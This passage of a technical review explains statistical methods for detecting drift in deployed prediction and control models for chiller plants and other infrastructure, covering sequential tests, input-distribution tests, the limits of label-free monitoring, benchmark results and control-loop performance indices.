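If all four percentages refer to the same average load, retraining removed an offset but did not reduce the scatter. Removing the offset helps in estimating savings, but offsets are what drift tests are meant to detect. Retraining therefore would not have made drift easier to detect and could have erased the evidence of it.

### Tests that allow constant checking

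An ordinary 95 per cent confidence bound is valid for a single check scheduled in advance. If an operator recalculates it every day, each calculation brings another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using simulated yes-or-no outcomes. They recomputed an ordinary bound with a nominal error rate of 10 per cent as data arrived, up to 1,000 observations, and the share of runs with a false alarm quickly passed 10 per cent.

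Dividing the error rate among the checks would restore the guarantee, but later checks would miss moderate changes. One scheme gives the i-th check a share of 6/(π²i²). The hundredth check then gets only about 0.000006 of the original 0.1, which makes its bound too wide to detect such changes.

Their alternative uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability, however often anyone looks. The operator first picks a loss, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad a prediction was. The average loss in the long run is called the risk. The test then works as follows:

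1. From data collected before deployment, compute an upper bound on the model's original risk.
2. After each new outcome, update a lower bound on the average risk since deployment.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance.

With an error rate of 5 per cent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, even if the test runs for decades. This is a stronger guarantee than an average interval between false alarms. The tolerance lets the operator ignore changes too small to matter, including input shift that does not harm the predictions. The operator can also replace the first step with a fixed limit, such as an average excess of 3 per cent, which removes the need to estimate the original risk.

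The method allows the risk to change over time, but it assumes independent observations. In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas raised the share of one class from 25 to 85 per cent in small steps, and the test consistently detected the harm. Their other experiments used image classifiers, so those experiments do not show how the test performs on plant data.

Two choices affect how well it would do there, and the first is the loss. Absolute error hardly responds to a small bias. When the mean residual in the example rises from 0 to 2 points, the average absolute error rises only from 4.0 to 4.3. A loss that increases with the signed residual would show the drift much sooner.

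The date the drift starts also matters, because the test averages over the whole time since deployment. In an idealised version with normal noise of known size, no tolerance and a 5 per cent error rate, the noise-free path triggers an alarm after about four months if the example's drift begins at deployment. If the drift begins after a healthy year, the old good results dilute the average and the alarm comes about six months after the drift begins. To remedy this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and stopping at the first alarm from any of them. This gives a weaker guarantee, that false alarms are at least 1/δ observations apart on average, where δ is each test's error rate.

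Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, build this restarting into a single statistic. A version for the plant could multiply evidence from day to day:

new M = (1 + r/25) × max(old M, 1).

If residuals never fall below −25 points, the factor is never negative. While the expected residual is zero or less, the factor averages at most 1, so multiplying by it does not increase M on average. Shin and colleagues require that, whenever the operator stops, the expected value of M is no larger than the expected number of days so far. In a healthy plant, an alarm set at M = 3,650 therefore takes at least 3,650 days on average to go off. The proof does not assume that residuals are normally distributed, and the threshold can be set without simulation.

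This method is slower than CUSUM. In the example, M would reach the threshold around day 146 without noise. But noise slows the growth of a product: a fall of 20 per cent followed by a rise of 20 per cent leaves M 4 per cent lower. With noise, M reaches the threshold at about day 170, compared with day 137 for CUSUM. Shin and colleagues illustrate their method with the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's points margins over eight seasons. They assumed only that no margin exceeds 80 points, set the false-alarm interval to at least 1,000 games and detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned. For an operator whose residuals have an awkward distribution, making such modest assumptions may justify waiting about a month longer.

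Later work extends the same ideas. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that its restarting scheme detects larger increases in loss sooner, on average. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, treat monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that the risk is below a limit ε. The bettor starts with 1 unit, and after each loss z the wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(z − ε), where λ is the stake. The monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the permitted error rate. For a 5 per cent error rate, the threshold is 20. With one loss a day, each 0.1 above the limit, and a stake of 1, wealth would grow by 10 per cent a day and pass that threshold after 32 days. The researchers tested the approach on outlier detection and on models that predict sets of possible answers.

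Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, address cases in which true outcomes are scarce. A second model guesses the missing outcomes, and the few real ones correct its bias:

estimated risk = average loss on guessed outcomes + (average true loss − average guessed loss, both on the cases with real outcomes).

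When the second model guesses well, the estimate varies less and the alarm can come earlier. The correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the guesses are bad, and the user can also give them less weight. The method might help a water-treatment plant that sends only a few samples a week to a laboratory, although Zhang and colleagues developed it for classification and tested it on images, language models and a telecommunications task. A chiller plant that can check every energy prediction against its meter has little to gain.

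### Results on real equipment

Published comparisons on infrastructure data are rare. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) applies a CUSUM chart and a Shewhart chart to an escalator's fault-free running times and repair times, both of which had become shorter. The CUSUM statistic passed 5.5 by the 16th observation, high enough to raise an alarm even with the threshold set to give about one false alarm every 3,000 observations. The Shewhart chart raised no alarm, even with its threshold set to give one false alarm every 50 observations.

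This result agrees with the theory, since the change was persistent and no single value was extreme. But it comes from one escalator, and the false-alarm intervals were calculated from a statistical model of the data, not by counting alarms on healthy machines. The data are also times between events, not the residuals of an energy model, so the 16 observations cannot be converted into days for a cooling plant.

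Energy residuals may be noisier than the example assumes. Ali and colleagues' hotel model had daily errors of 8.6 to 13.1 per cent seven to eleven months after training. With a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 5, CUSUM would need roughly 160 days to detect the same drift if daily errors were independent.

Operators can get more relevant figures from their own logs. They can run a test over a healthy period and count the alarms, then add an artificial ramp of 0.02 points a day to the same residuals and measure the detection delay. Repeating this with different start dates shows how much the result depends on the season. CRAN's *Statistical Process Control* (2025), a free R package, can help operators choose the first settings. It calculates false-alarm intervals and delays for EWMA and CUSUM charts, including under drift. It assumes normally distributed, independent data, and the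 independence assumption often fails.

### Correlated errors

If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.7, as in the dashboard example, a CUSUM set for independent days gives a false alarm every month or two instead of every ten years, because it counts each day of a hot spell as separate evidence.

A less obvious problem with a Shewhart chart is that its estimate of σ can be too small. *Modeling and detecting change in temporal networks* estimates σ from the differences between successive values, a common method because a slow trend hardly affects it. But correlated neighbours differ less than independent ones, so with a correlation of 0.7 the estimate is only √(1 − 0.7), or 0.55, times the true value. Limits meant to lie three standard deviations from the mean are then only 1.6 away, and a healthy plant exceeds the upper one on about one day in 20.

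The usual remedy is to remove the predictable part of each residual before testing. With a correlation of 0.7, the operator monitors

r − 0.7 × yesterday's r.

These corrected values are independent if the correlation fades by the same factor each day, so the standard thresholds apply again. However, the correction also shrinks a lasting rise of 1 point in the residual to 0.3 points, while the standard deviation falls only from 5 to 3.6. CUSUM with suitable settings would now need about 180 days to find the example's drift. The operator should estimate the correlation from a healthy period, because drift would raise the estimate and make the correction too strong.

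Another option is to keep the original residuals and raise the threshold until the test gives few enough alarms on healthy data. This is easier to explain to staff, but it needs a long healthy record, because two years of logs are too short to verify a ten-year false-alarm interval directly.

Tests that allow constant checking can still have this problem. Shin and colleagues do not require independent data, and Timans and colleagues place no restriction on how conditions shift. But Timans and colleagues test the claim that the expected loss, given everything that has happened so far, is below the limit at every step. On the third day of a hot spell, the expected residual is above its long-run average, so the claim is false even though the plant is healthy. An alarm would be correct by the test's definition but would send an engineer to look for a fault that does not exist.

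### Seasonal errors

Seasons cause a similar failure over a longer period. With the earlier seasonal swing of 3 points either side of the yearly mean, the average residual exceeds CUSUM's allowance of 1.25 points for about 130 days a year. During those days C would climb by about 30, nearly three times the threshold, so the test would raise an alarm every summer even at a healthy plant. Removing yesterday's influence from each residual does not solve this, because it shrinks the seasonal swing and the drift by almost the same proportion.

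The operator has to model the season instead. One way is to fit the healthy residuals as a function of outdoor temperature, humidity and load, then subtract the fitted values from later residuals. The fit must stay frozen and must not include the date as an input, or it will gradually learn the drift and remove it too. It also needs data from a full year, because a fit to spring data alone gives little information about how a healthy plant behaves in August.

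Another approach is to compare current data only with reference data from similar conditions. Jourdan found that the data in his manufacturing cases violated the independence assumption behind common drift tests, and proposed a step called Localized Reference Drift Detection, which narrows the reference set in this way before the comparison. In a cooling plant, this would mean comparing a humid 32°C day with earlier humid days at about that temperature. There may be no comparable earlier data for the first day at 38°C.

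## What can be detected before outcomes are known?

Every test in the previous section needs a measured outcome, and some outcomes, such as laboratory results at a water-treatment works, arrive days late. In the meantime, an operator can examine the model's inputs, predictions and uncertainty. For example, the operator can tell that a 38°C day is unlike the model's training data before the energy meter shows how the plant performed. Tests on these quantities can detect input shift early, but they can miss concept drift completely, however much data they use.

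### One measurement at a time

The population stability index (PSI) compares how often a measurement falls into each of several ranges, or bins. If a bin held a share p of the reference readings and now holds a share q,

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p), summed over the bins.

Suppose an engineer sorts last year's cooling loads into four bins of 25 per cent each, and this month's shares are 20, 25, 25 and 30 per cent. The two middle bins add nothing to the population stability index. The first adds −0.05 × ln 0.8 = 0.011 and the last adds 0.05 × ln 1.2 = 0.009, so the index is about 0.02, far below the usual warning level of 0.1. A value above 0.2 usually counts as drift, a threshold that *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) calls a common industry heuristic.

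These levels take no account of sample size. Two samples of n and m independent readings from the same distribution, sorted into B bins, have an average PSI of roughly

(B − 1)(1/n + 1/m).

With four bins, 30 daily values and a 90-day reference, that is 0.13, so the warning would often trigger in a month when nothing changed.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. For every value v, it compares the share of old readings below v with the share of new readings below v, and takes the largest gap. At the usual 5 per cent error rate, the test reports a change if the gap exceeds about

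1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m).

In the example above, the largest gap at the bin edges is 5 percentage points. Comparing 30 daily readings with 90 gives a limit of 29 points, so the gap is not significant. With readings every five minutes, n is 8,640 and m is 25,920. The limit falls to 1.7 points, and the same gap is highly significant. The formula also assumes that readings are independent, which five-minute readings are not. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in operation.

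### Combinations of measurements

PSI and the KS test are usually applied to each sensor separately, so they can miss a change in the relationship between measurements. For example, suppose cooling loads at a site used to rise with temperature but now fall as it rises. Temperature and load could each have the same distribution as before, in which case testing them separately would not detect the change.

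Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this. It uses a similarity function k, for instance

k(a, b) = exp(−distance² / 2h²),

which is 1 for identical readings and approaches 0 for very different ones. The user chooses the width h. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new).

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are nearly equal and MMD² is close to zero. If temperature and load are scaled so that high is +1 and low is −1, the old days lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the new days at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). With h = 1, the first two averages are 0.51 each and the third is 0.14, so MMD² is about 0.75, although PSI and KS are zero for both sensors. To set a threshold, an analyst can shuffle the old and new days together many times and see how large MMD² becomes by chance.

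Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old data from new, then test it on days held back from training. If it does no better than guessing, it has found no difference. With 200 test days, half old and half new, an accuracy above about 56 per cent would be unusual by chance. The classifier can also show which inputs changed, helping an engineer decide where to look. The engineer has to remove inputs that only record the passing of time, such as a running-hours meter, because they would let the classifier separate the two periods perfectly even at a healthy plant.

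Mahalanobis distance scores a single reading instead of a whole month. In the form that Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, use, the score of a reading x is

(x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the average of the healthy data, Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the measurements vary together, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Take two measurements with a correlation of 0.8, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and ignore λ. A day on which both are two standard deviations above average scores 4.4. A day on which one is two above and the other two below scores 40. For normally distributed data, 99 per cent of healthy days score below 9.2, so only the second day is unusual.

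### Disagreement between models

A model's own uncertainty offers another signal. As in the 2022 cooling controller, an operator can measure it by how far several separately trained models disagree. For M models with predictions ŷ₁ to ŷ_M and an average prediction ȳ, the disagreement is

(1/M) Σ (ŷ_m − ȳ)².

If three models predict 500, 510 and 520 kW, their disagreement, measured as variance, is about 67 kW², which is a standard deviation of about 8 kW. Predictions tend to differ more in unfamiliar conditions, where the training data constrain them less. But if all three models predict 510 kW and the plant draws 560 kW, the disagreement is zero even though every prediction is wrong by 50 kW.

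### Betting that something has changed

A conformal test martingale accumulates evidence from day to day and limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe the standard version, which works as follows:

1. Give each day a score for how strange it is, such as its Mahalanobis distance.
2. Count the earlier days that were stranger than today, add a random number between 0 and 1, and divide by the total number of days including today. The result is today's p-value.
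3. Multiply the current wealth, which starts at 1, by 1 + ε(p − 0.5). Setting ε to −1 is a bet on small p-values, which come from strange days.
4. Raise an alarm when wealth reaches a threshold c.

If four of 99 earlier days were stranger than today, p lies between 0.04 and 0.05, and the wealth grows by about 45 per cent. The guarantee assumes the days are exchangeable, meaning any order of them is equally likely. Under that assumption, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the factor in step 3 averages 1, and the chance that wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c, however long the test runs. For a threshold of 20, that chance is at most 5 per cent.

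Wealth can shrink on most paths even when the average factor is 1. With ε fixed at −1, it typically falls by about 4 per cent a day at a healthy plant, leaving about 1 per cent after 100 days. If drift starts then, wealth must recover from that loss before it can trigger an alarm. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), which applies these martingales to the decision to retrain a model, notes that its versions lose wealth when the data are exchangeable. Prinster and colleagues limit the loss by spreading the wealth over several bets, including the option of not betting.

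*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) demonstrates the method on a stream of 2,000 observations. In the second half, the share of anomalies rises steadily from 0 to 100 per cent, and the martingale detects the change with a false-alarm limit of 0.1 per cent. A plant's drift would usually be much smaller and slower. Plant data are also rarely exchangeable, because hot days come in spells and seasons, so the false-alarm limit would not hold without a correction for weather.

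### Why a fouled condenser can go undetected

The condenser is the heat exchanger in which a chiller releases its heat. Suppose a frozen model predicts the chiller's power from weather and load alone, and scale then builds up in the condenser while weather and load keep the same pattern:

| Conditions | Share of days | Power when clean | Power when fouled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 70% | 400 kW | 440 kW |
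| Hot | 30% | 600 kW | 690 kW |
| Average | | 460 kW | 515 kW |

The plant uses 12 per cent more power, but the inputs have not changed, so the model's predictions still average 460 kW, with the same spread as before.

No cleverer test on the same inputs would help, as a short proof shows. An alarm rule takes a record of inputs x₁, …, xₙ and returns A = 1 for an alarm or A = 0 for none. A rule that uses a frozen model's predictions, confidence or ensemble disagreement has the same form, because the model computes all of these from the inputs. The chance of an alarm is therefore

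P(alarm) = Σ A(x₁, …, xₙ) P(x₁, …, xₙ), summed over all possible records.

The relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y | x), does not appear in this formula. If fouling leaves the distribution of input records unchanged, every term in the sum is also unchanged, so a rule that raises an alarm in 5 per cent of healthy months will also raise one in 5 per cent of fouled months. This is true for any n, so more data cannot change it.

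Solozobov checked the result on 1.37 million Lending Club loans covering 11 years. When he altered only the relation between borrowers' data and repayment, all four of his monitors gave exactly the same readings. The monitors don't use outcomes, so their readings could not have changed, and the experiment mainly confirms that the software works as intended. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states more generally that, without outcomes, a test can find only input shift or a mixture of input shift and concept drift.

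Many input tests are nonetheless sold or described as detectors of concept drift. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), they rely on the assumption that inputs and their relation to outcomes often change together. For example, scale might build up in a cooling plant's condenser during a hot summer. An input test would raise an alarm because of the heat, but it would raise the same alarm at a plant with a clean condenser.

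The proof depends on which sensors the model reads. Refrigerant condenses at a higher temperature in a fouled condenser, so if the model reads that temperature, fouling changes the input distribution and a test may detect it. Adding sensors that respond to expected faults is probably the best way to improve an input test. Feedback limits which sensors are useful, because a variable that a control loop holds at its setpoint will hardly move. In the earlier example of the fouled valve, an input test would have detected a change in the valve's position but not in the room's temperature.

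The other option is to use some outcomes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that standard two-sample tests can compare inputs and outcomes jointly once the outcomes are known, although they cannot compare the relation P(y | x) directly. Prinster and colleagues run one martingale on inputs alone and another whose scores include outcomes. In their simulated case of concept drift, only the second detected the change.

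### When a large change does no harm

False alarms are also common. Suppose a university empties for the summer and its cooling load drops. Four load bins that each held 25 per cent of the hours now hold 55, 30, 10 and 5 per cent, which gives a PSI of 0.70, more than three times the usual drift threshold. If the training data included earlier summers, the model may still predict power as accurately as before. Retraining it on the quiet weeks alone could make its autumn predictions less accurate.

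The literature often reports this weakness. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) says existing methods detect any change in the data, whether or not it affects the model, so staff waste effort collecting outcomes to check false alarms. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) notes that watching the model's predictions instead of its inputs does not solve the problem, because it is still hard to separate noise from a real change. In Solozobov's loan data, ordinary changes over the years were enough to push his combined severity score to its maximum in the later periods.

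How much an input change matters depends on the model. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, a 2023 survey, calls the connection between model loss and real drift "rather vague" and says it depends heavily on the type of model and the set-up.

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) used a simulation of local power networks to test whether any of these signals tracks the harm. Zhang trained a controller to set generators, batteries, capacitors and transformers on a network with 907 connection points. An ensemble of neural networks predicted the future reward of each action. Zhang used their disagreement as the warning score and compared it with four scores, including Mahalanobis distance, that measure only how unusual the inputs are.

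All five scores detected unfamiliar conditions well. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.97 to 0.99 for the ensembles, depending on their size, and 0.97 to 0.98 for the other scores. The scores differed much more when Zhang compared them with how badly the controller performed in the unfamiliar episodes. The rank correlation with lost reward was 0.61 for disagreement and between −0.16 and −0.22 for the other four scores, so the episodes those four rated most unfamiliar were, if anything, slightly less harmful. The correlation with the penalty for breaking network limits was 0.46 for disagreement and at most 0.11 for the rest.

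Disagreement therefore seems to indicate harm better than novelty does, at least for input shift. Zhang's introduction mentions ageing cables and transformers as a cause of small, cumulative changes, but the test scenarios changed the loads, solar output, prices and sensor readings, not the cables. By the proof above, an aged cable would not change disagreement unless the ageing also changed what the controller measures.

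The warning was also rather imprecise. When Zhang set the threshold to miss about 10 per cent of the critical states in a calibration set, the system handed control to a conventional optimiser in 75.8 per cent of the test episodes. This removed 94 per cent of the excess constraint cost in critical states, but an operator might question the value of a learned controller that hands over so often. Allowing a miss rate of about 20 per cent reduced handovers to 61.5 per cent of episodes and still removed 88 per cent of the excess cost.

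### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some methods go further and estimate how accurate the model currently is. The most common is importance weighting, which reuses the errors from the reference period but gives more weight to conditions that have become more frequent. Each old error gets the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

Suppose the model's average error was 2 per cent on mild days and 6 per cent on hot ones, and 70 per cent of days were mild, so its overall error was 3.2 per cent. If only 40 per cent of days are now mild, each past mild day gets a weight of 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 and each past hot day a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2, and the estimated error rises to 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.4 per cent. The estimate is right if the model's average errors on mild and hot days are still 2 and 6 per cent.

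In the fouled-condenser case, the weather has not changed, so every weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 3.2 per cent. The true error is about 10 per cent on mild days and 15 per cent on hot ones, or 11.5 per cent overall. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists several alternatives to importance weighting and notes that such methods commonly assume that P(y | x) has not changed. The table also includes another alternative, from Solozobov's survey, in which a second model predicts the first one's errors.

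| Method | What has to be true | What happens when the condenser fouls |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | The same conditions still produce the same outcomes, and all current conditions occur in the reference data | The old errors come from a clean condenser |
| Confidence scores | The model's confidence still matches how often it is right | Confidence stays the same while errors grow |
| A performance predictor trained on simulated shifts | Real changes resemble the simulated ones | The inputs look like those of a healthy plant |
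| Optimal transport, which matches new readings to old ones | The readings have moved but their outcomes have not | The outcomes have moved but the readings have not |
| A second model that predicts the first one's errors | The second model is still accurate | It also learned from the clean plant |

These estimates are most useful when engineers have good reason to think the equipment is unchanged, for example in the first heat wave after a thorough service. Even then, weighting cannot estimate the error on a day hotter than any in the reference data, because no errors were recorded at that temperature.

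### OOD-RL-Bench

Mittag and colleagues built OOD-RL-Bench to compare detectors of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, on a controller trained by reinforcement learning (RL). Their published experiment uses only LunarLander-v3, a simple simulation in which a policy lands a small craft. The policy reads eight values, including position, speed and tilt, and at each step either fires one of three engines or does nothing. The researchers trained it until it landed reliably, then froze it.

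They fitted eight detectors to 30 healthy runs of up to 500 steps. They then introduced nine kinds of change at step 166 and tested each on 20 runs. The table gives averages over the nine changes. The AUROC compares each disturbed step with a healthy one at the same point in a run. The delay is the number of steps from the change to the first alarm. If a run had no alarm, its delay is set to 334, the number of steps left after the change.

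| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble dynamics model | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 272 |
| Time-series features | Averages, slopes and similar statistics over a moving window | 0.839 | 49 |
| Kernel density | How rare the data were in healthy runs | 0.730 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of several models' predictions | 0.720 | 132 |
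| Autoencoder | Error after compressing and rebuilding the data | 0.705 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the healthy average | 0.649 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | How fast similar paths separate | 0.539 | 262 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation from the healthy average | 0.495 | 146 |

The ensemble dynamics model compares its prediction with the state that follows, which gives a residual after a delay of one step. The proof about input-only tests therefore does not apply to it. A plant operator could similarly predict the next few minutes of sensor readings and compare them with the actual readings, instead of waiting for a monthly energy statement.

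The results varied greatly between the kinds of change:

| Change | Best AUROC | Delay of that detector | Shortest delay of any detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| Readings that drop to zero | 0.998 | 1 | 1 |
| Readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden jump in the level and spread of readings | 0.997 | 0 | 0 |
| Readings that arrive late | 0.697 | 323 | 73 |
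| An engine command that sticks | 0.919 | 45 | 32 |
| All movements scaled up | 0.927 | 297 | 27 |
| Movements scaled up only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 334 | 146 |
| Movements scaled up gradually | 0.869 | 326 | 81 |

The researchers created the first five faults by editing recorded runs. They created the other four by disturbing the simulation while the policy was flying, so its later actions responded to the fault.

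The gradual change is the closest to drift. The scale of the movements rose linearly over 200 steps, to 2.5 times normal at the highest severity, and then stayed there. The ensemble dynamics model was best at ranking drifting steps above healthy ones, with an AUROC of 0.869, but it raised its first alarm after 326 steps on average, long after the ramp had ended. Its threshold was the highest score from healthy validation data, and most drifting steps scored below it until late in the run. A threshold low enough to catch 95 per cent of the drifting steps would also have flagged 49 per cent of the healthy ones.

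The time-series detector was the fastest, with a delay of 81 steps, when the ramp was about 40 per cent complete. But this delay may make the detector look better than it is. Most detectors used a high percentile of healthy scores as their threshold. If that were the 99th percentile and steps were independent, a healthy run would also produce its first alarm after about 100 steps on average. The delay would be much easier to interpret alongside the time to the first alarm in undisturbed runs.

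CUSUM did no better than guessing on average, although Mittag and colleagues had expected it to suit sustained changes. One difficulty was that its scores tended to rise during healthy runs too. This problem was worst for Lyapunov divergence. When the researchers scored healthy runs as if a change had occurred at step 166, Lyapunov divergence still separated the early steps from the late ones with an AUROC of 0.81. Comparing steps at the same point in different runs removed this effect.

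### How far a lunar lander resembles a cooling plant

In the benchmark, as in infrastructure, the policy's actions affect what it measures next. This similarity is important, but the benchmark is much simpler in most other ways. Each run is short and starts afresh, whereas a plant runs for years through changing seasons. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 200 decisions in under 17 hours and about 105,000 in a year. In the numerical example from the first section, drift takes a full year to reach 7 per cent.

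Small changes were hard to detect even in the simulation. When all movements became 15 per cent larger at once, the ensemble dynamics model had an AUROC of 0.61. When they became 2.2 times their normal size, its AUROC was 0.93. A plant operator can average over months, which would help with small changes, but the benchmark does not test this.

Other simulated results look better because the changes are larger. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) made the torso of a simulated walking figure three to eight times as heavy. Detectors based on Mahalanobis distance or a mixture of normal distributions reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on the walker and on a second simulated body, including for weights that Zhao had not used to calibrate them. However, they could hardly distinguish one weight from another, and detecting the change did not show how the controller should correct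 its actions. These studies are useful for comparing detectors, but their delays and detection rates would poorly predict how well detectors find the smaller, slower changes of drift in a real chiller plant.

### Which log should serve as the reference?

All these tests need healthy data for comparison. The training log, though an obvious choice, may be the wrong baseline for a learned controller, because it records how the old controller ran the plant and the new one runs it differently. Suppose the old rules kept the chilled water temperature in its middle range 90 per cent of the time, and above and below that range 5 per cent of the time each. The learned controller keeps it in the middle range 40 per cent of the time, and above and below 30 per cent each. The PSI is then 1.3, more than six times the drift threshold, even though the equipment is exactly as it was in training.

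Such an alarm is partly justified, because the model is now working in conditions where it has less data, which can cause what Lippi calls the action error. But the alarm would never stop, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. Mittag and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting their detectors to healthy runs of the same frozen policy. An operator could fit detectors to data from the first weeks after commissioning, if engineers checked the sensors and equipment at the time.

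It also helps to separate the inputs that the controller cannot influence, such as the weather, from those that it can, such as water temperatures and valve positions. Years of old records can serve as the reference for the first group, whichever controller was running, but the reference for the second group must come from the current policy. If the second group shifts while weather and load stay the same and the policy is frozen, the plant or a sensor has probably changed. The kernel-density detector found the lunar lander's stuck engine command in this way, because the fault pushed the craft into states that healthy runs rarely visited.

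A controller that keeps learning makes such comparisons harder. The 2022 cooling controller retrained its networks every day, so its choice of setpoints could change even if the plant was stable. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) raises a similar concern about conformal martingales, questioning what the assumption of exchangeable scores is worth when the model under test produces the scores. Computing the scores with a frozen copy of the model removes one source of change, but the plant's data still come from the controller that is learning. An operator who wants a stable reference could hold the policy fixed for several weeks at a time and start a new reference after each update, but the controller would learn more slowly and each version would have only a short record.

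## How can an operator tell whether the model, a sensor or the equipment has changed?

When a cooling plant uses more energy than its model predicts, the residual between actual and predicted use does not identify the cause. A heat exchanger may have fouled, a temperature sensor may have lost its calibration, the building may need cooling at different hours, or someone may have updated the software. The wrong repair can make things worse. For example, retraining the model on readings from a biased sensor would build the bias into the model. Control engineers have several ways to narrow down the cause, most of which predate neural-network controllers, but each can distinguish between only some of the possibilities.

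### Comparing a loop with the best possible one

An operator can start by checking the ordinary feedback loops. The usual measure is the minimum-variance index, or Harris index, based on 1989 work by Thomas Harris. It compares a loop's actual fluctuations with the smallest that any feedback controller could achieve.

Some fluctuation is unavoidable because of delay. If b sampling periods pass between moving a valve and the first effect on the temperature, no feedback can correct a disturbance during that time. Let y be the loop's error, the reading minus the setpoint, written as a weighted sum of random shocks a:

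y_t = a_t + ψ₁a_(t−1) + ψ₂a_(t−2) + …

The weight ψ₁ is the share of a shock that remains after one period, ψ₂ the share after two, and so on. Feedback cannot change the first b terms, so the lowest achievable variance is

σ²_mv = (1 + ψ₁² + … + ψ²_(b−1)) σ_a²,

where σ_a² is the variance of the shocks. The index is

σ²_mv / σ²_y.

A value near 1 means the loop is about as steady as it can be. The University of Alberta's *Univariate Performance Assessment (UVPA)*, a program for calculating the index, uses this scale. Harris and Seppala's *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques* subtracts the ratio from 1, so 0 is best on its scale.

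The calculation needs only the delay and a stretch of normal operation without setpoint changes. The analyst fits a time-series model that predicts the error from its own past, derives the weights from that model and divides the two variances. If the delay is uncertain, Harris and Seppala suggest also calculating the index with a longer horizon, which does not require knowing the delay exactly.

A simple loop shows why a low value does not identify the culprit. In each period the controller moves a valve by K times the error, and each unit of movement corrects g units of error one period later. If a shock lasts until the controller corrects it, then

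new y = (1 − gK) × old y + new shock,

and the index is 1 − (1 − gK)². With g = 1 and K = 0.8, it is 0.96. If fouling cuts g to 0.8, as in the earlier valve example, the index falls to 0.87. But a software update that lowered K from 0.8 to 0.64 would have exactly the same effect, because only the product gK matters. The index would also fall to 0.87 with a clean valve and unchanged software if 17 per cent of each change in heat load carried over into the next period. And if the thermometer began to read 1°C too low, the index would stay at 0.96, because the loop would hold the wrong temperature just as steadily.

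Harris and Seppala also analysed about 5,000 minutes of data from four loops on an industrial distillation column. Only the feed-flow loop came close to its best possible performance. The flow from the bottom of the column and the liquid level in the reboiler both cycled every seven minutes, but studying each loop alone could not reveal whether one was disturbing the other.

The index assumes that the loop is roughly linear, and an engineer has to treat separately any periods when a valve was at its limit. When a learned controller chooses the setpoints, the index is mainly useful for ruling out trouble in the PID loops underneath. It can't detect a poor choice of setpoint, because a loop that follows a wasteful setpoint perfectly would still score close to 1.

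### Finding the wrong part of a predictive model

A model predictive controller relies on a model of how each input affects each output. Model-plant mismatch is the difference between the model's response and the plant's. A large controller may contain dozens of input-output relations, and measuring them all again would disrupt production, so it helps to find the inaccurate ones from existing records.

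If the inputs moved independently, an analyst could simply correlate the model's error with each of them. But a controller often moves several inputs together. Take a plant where fan speed and pump speed have a correlation of 0.8, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The model has the pump right but the fan wrong, so that

model error = 0.5 × fan speed + noise,

with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The error then has a correlation of 0.71 with fan speed and 0.57 with pump speed, which makes the pump model look almost as bad.

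Partial correlation removes this confusion. To test the fan, the analyst uses regression to remove the part of both the error and the fan speed that the pump speed predicts, then correlates what remains. The partial correlation is 0.51 for the fan and zero for the pump.

Feedback causes a further problem, because unmeasured heat affects both the model's error and the controller's inputs and so correlates the two even if the model is perfect. Badwe, Shah and colleagues proposed a procedure in 2008 that deals with both problems, in *Model-Plant Mismatch Detection in MPC Applications using Partial Correlation Analysis*:

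1. Choose a period with plenty of setpoint changes.
2. Fit a model of how setpoints and disturbances affect each input, and keep only the part of the input that comes from the setpoints.
3. Subtract from that part whatever the other inputs predict.
4. Subtract from the model's error whatever the other inputs predict.
5. Correlate the two remainders. A clear correlation points to a mismatch between that input and that output.

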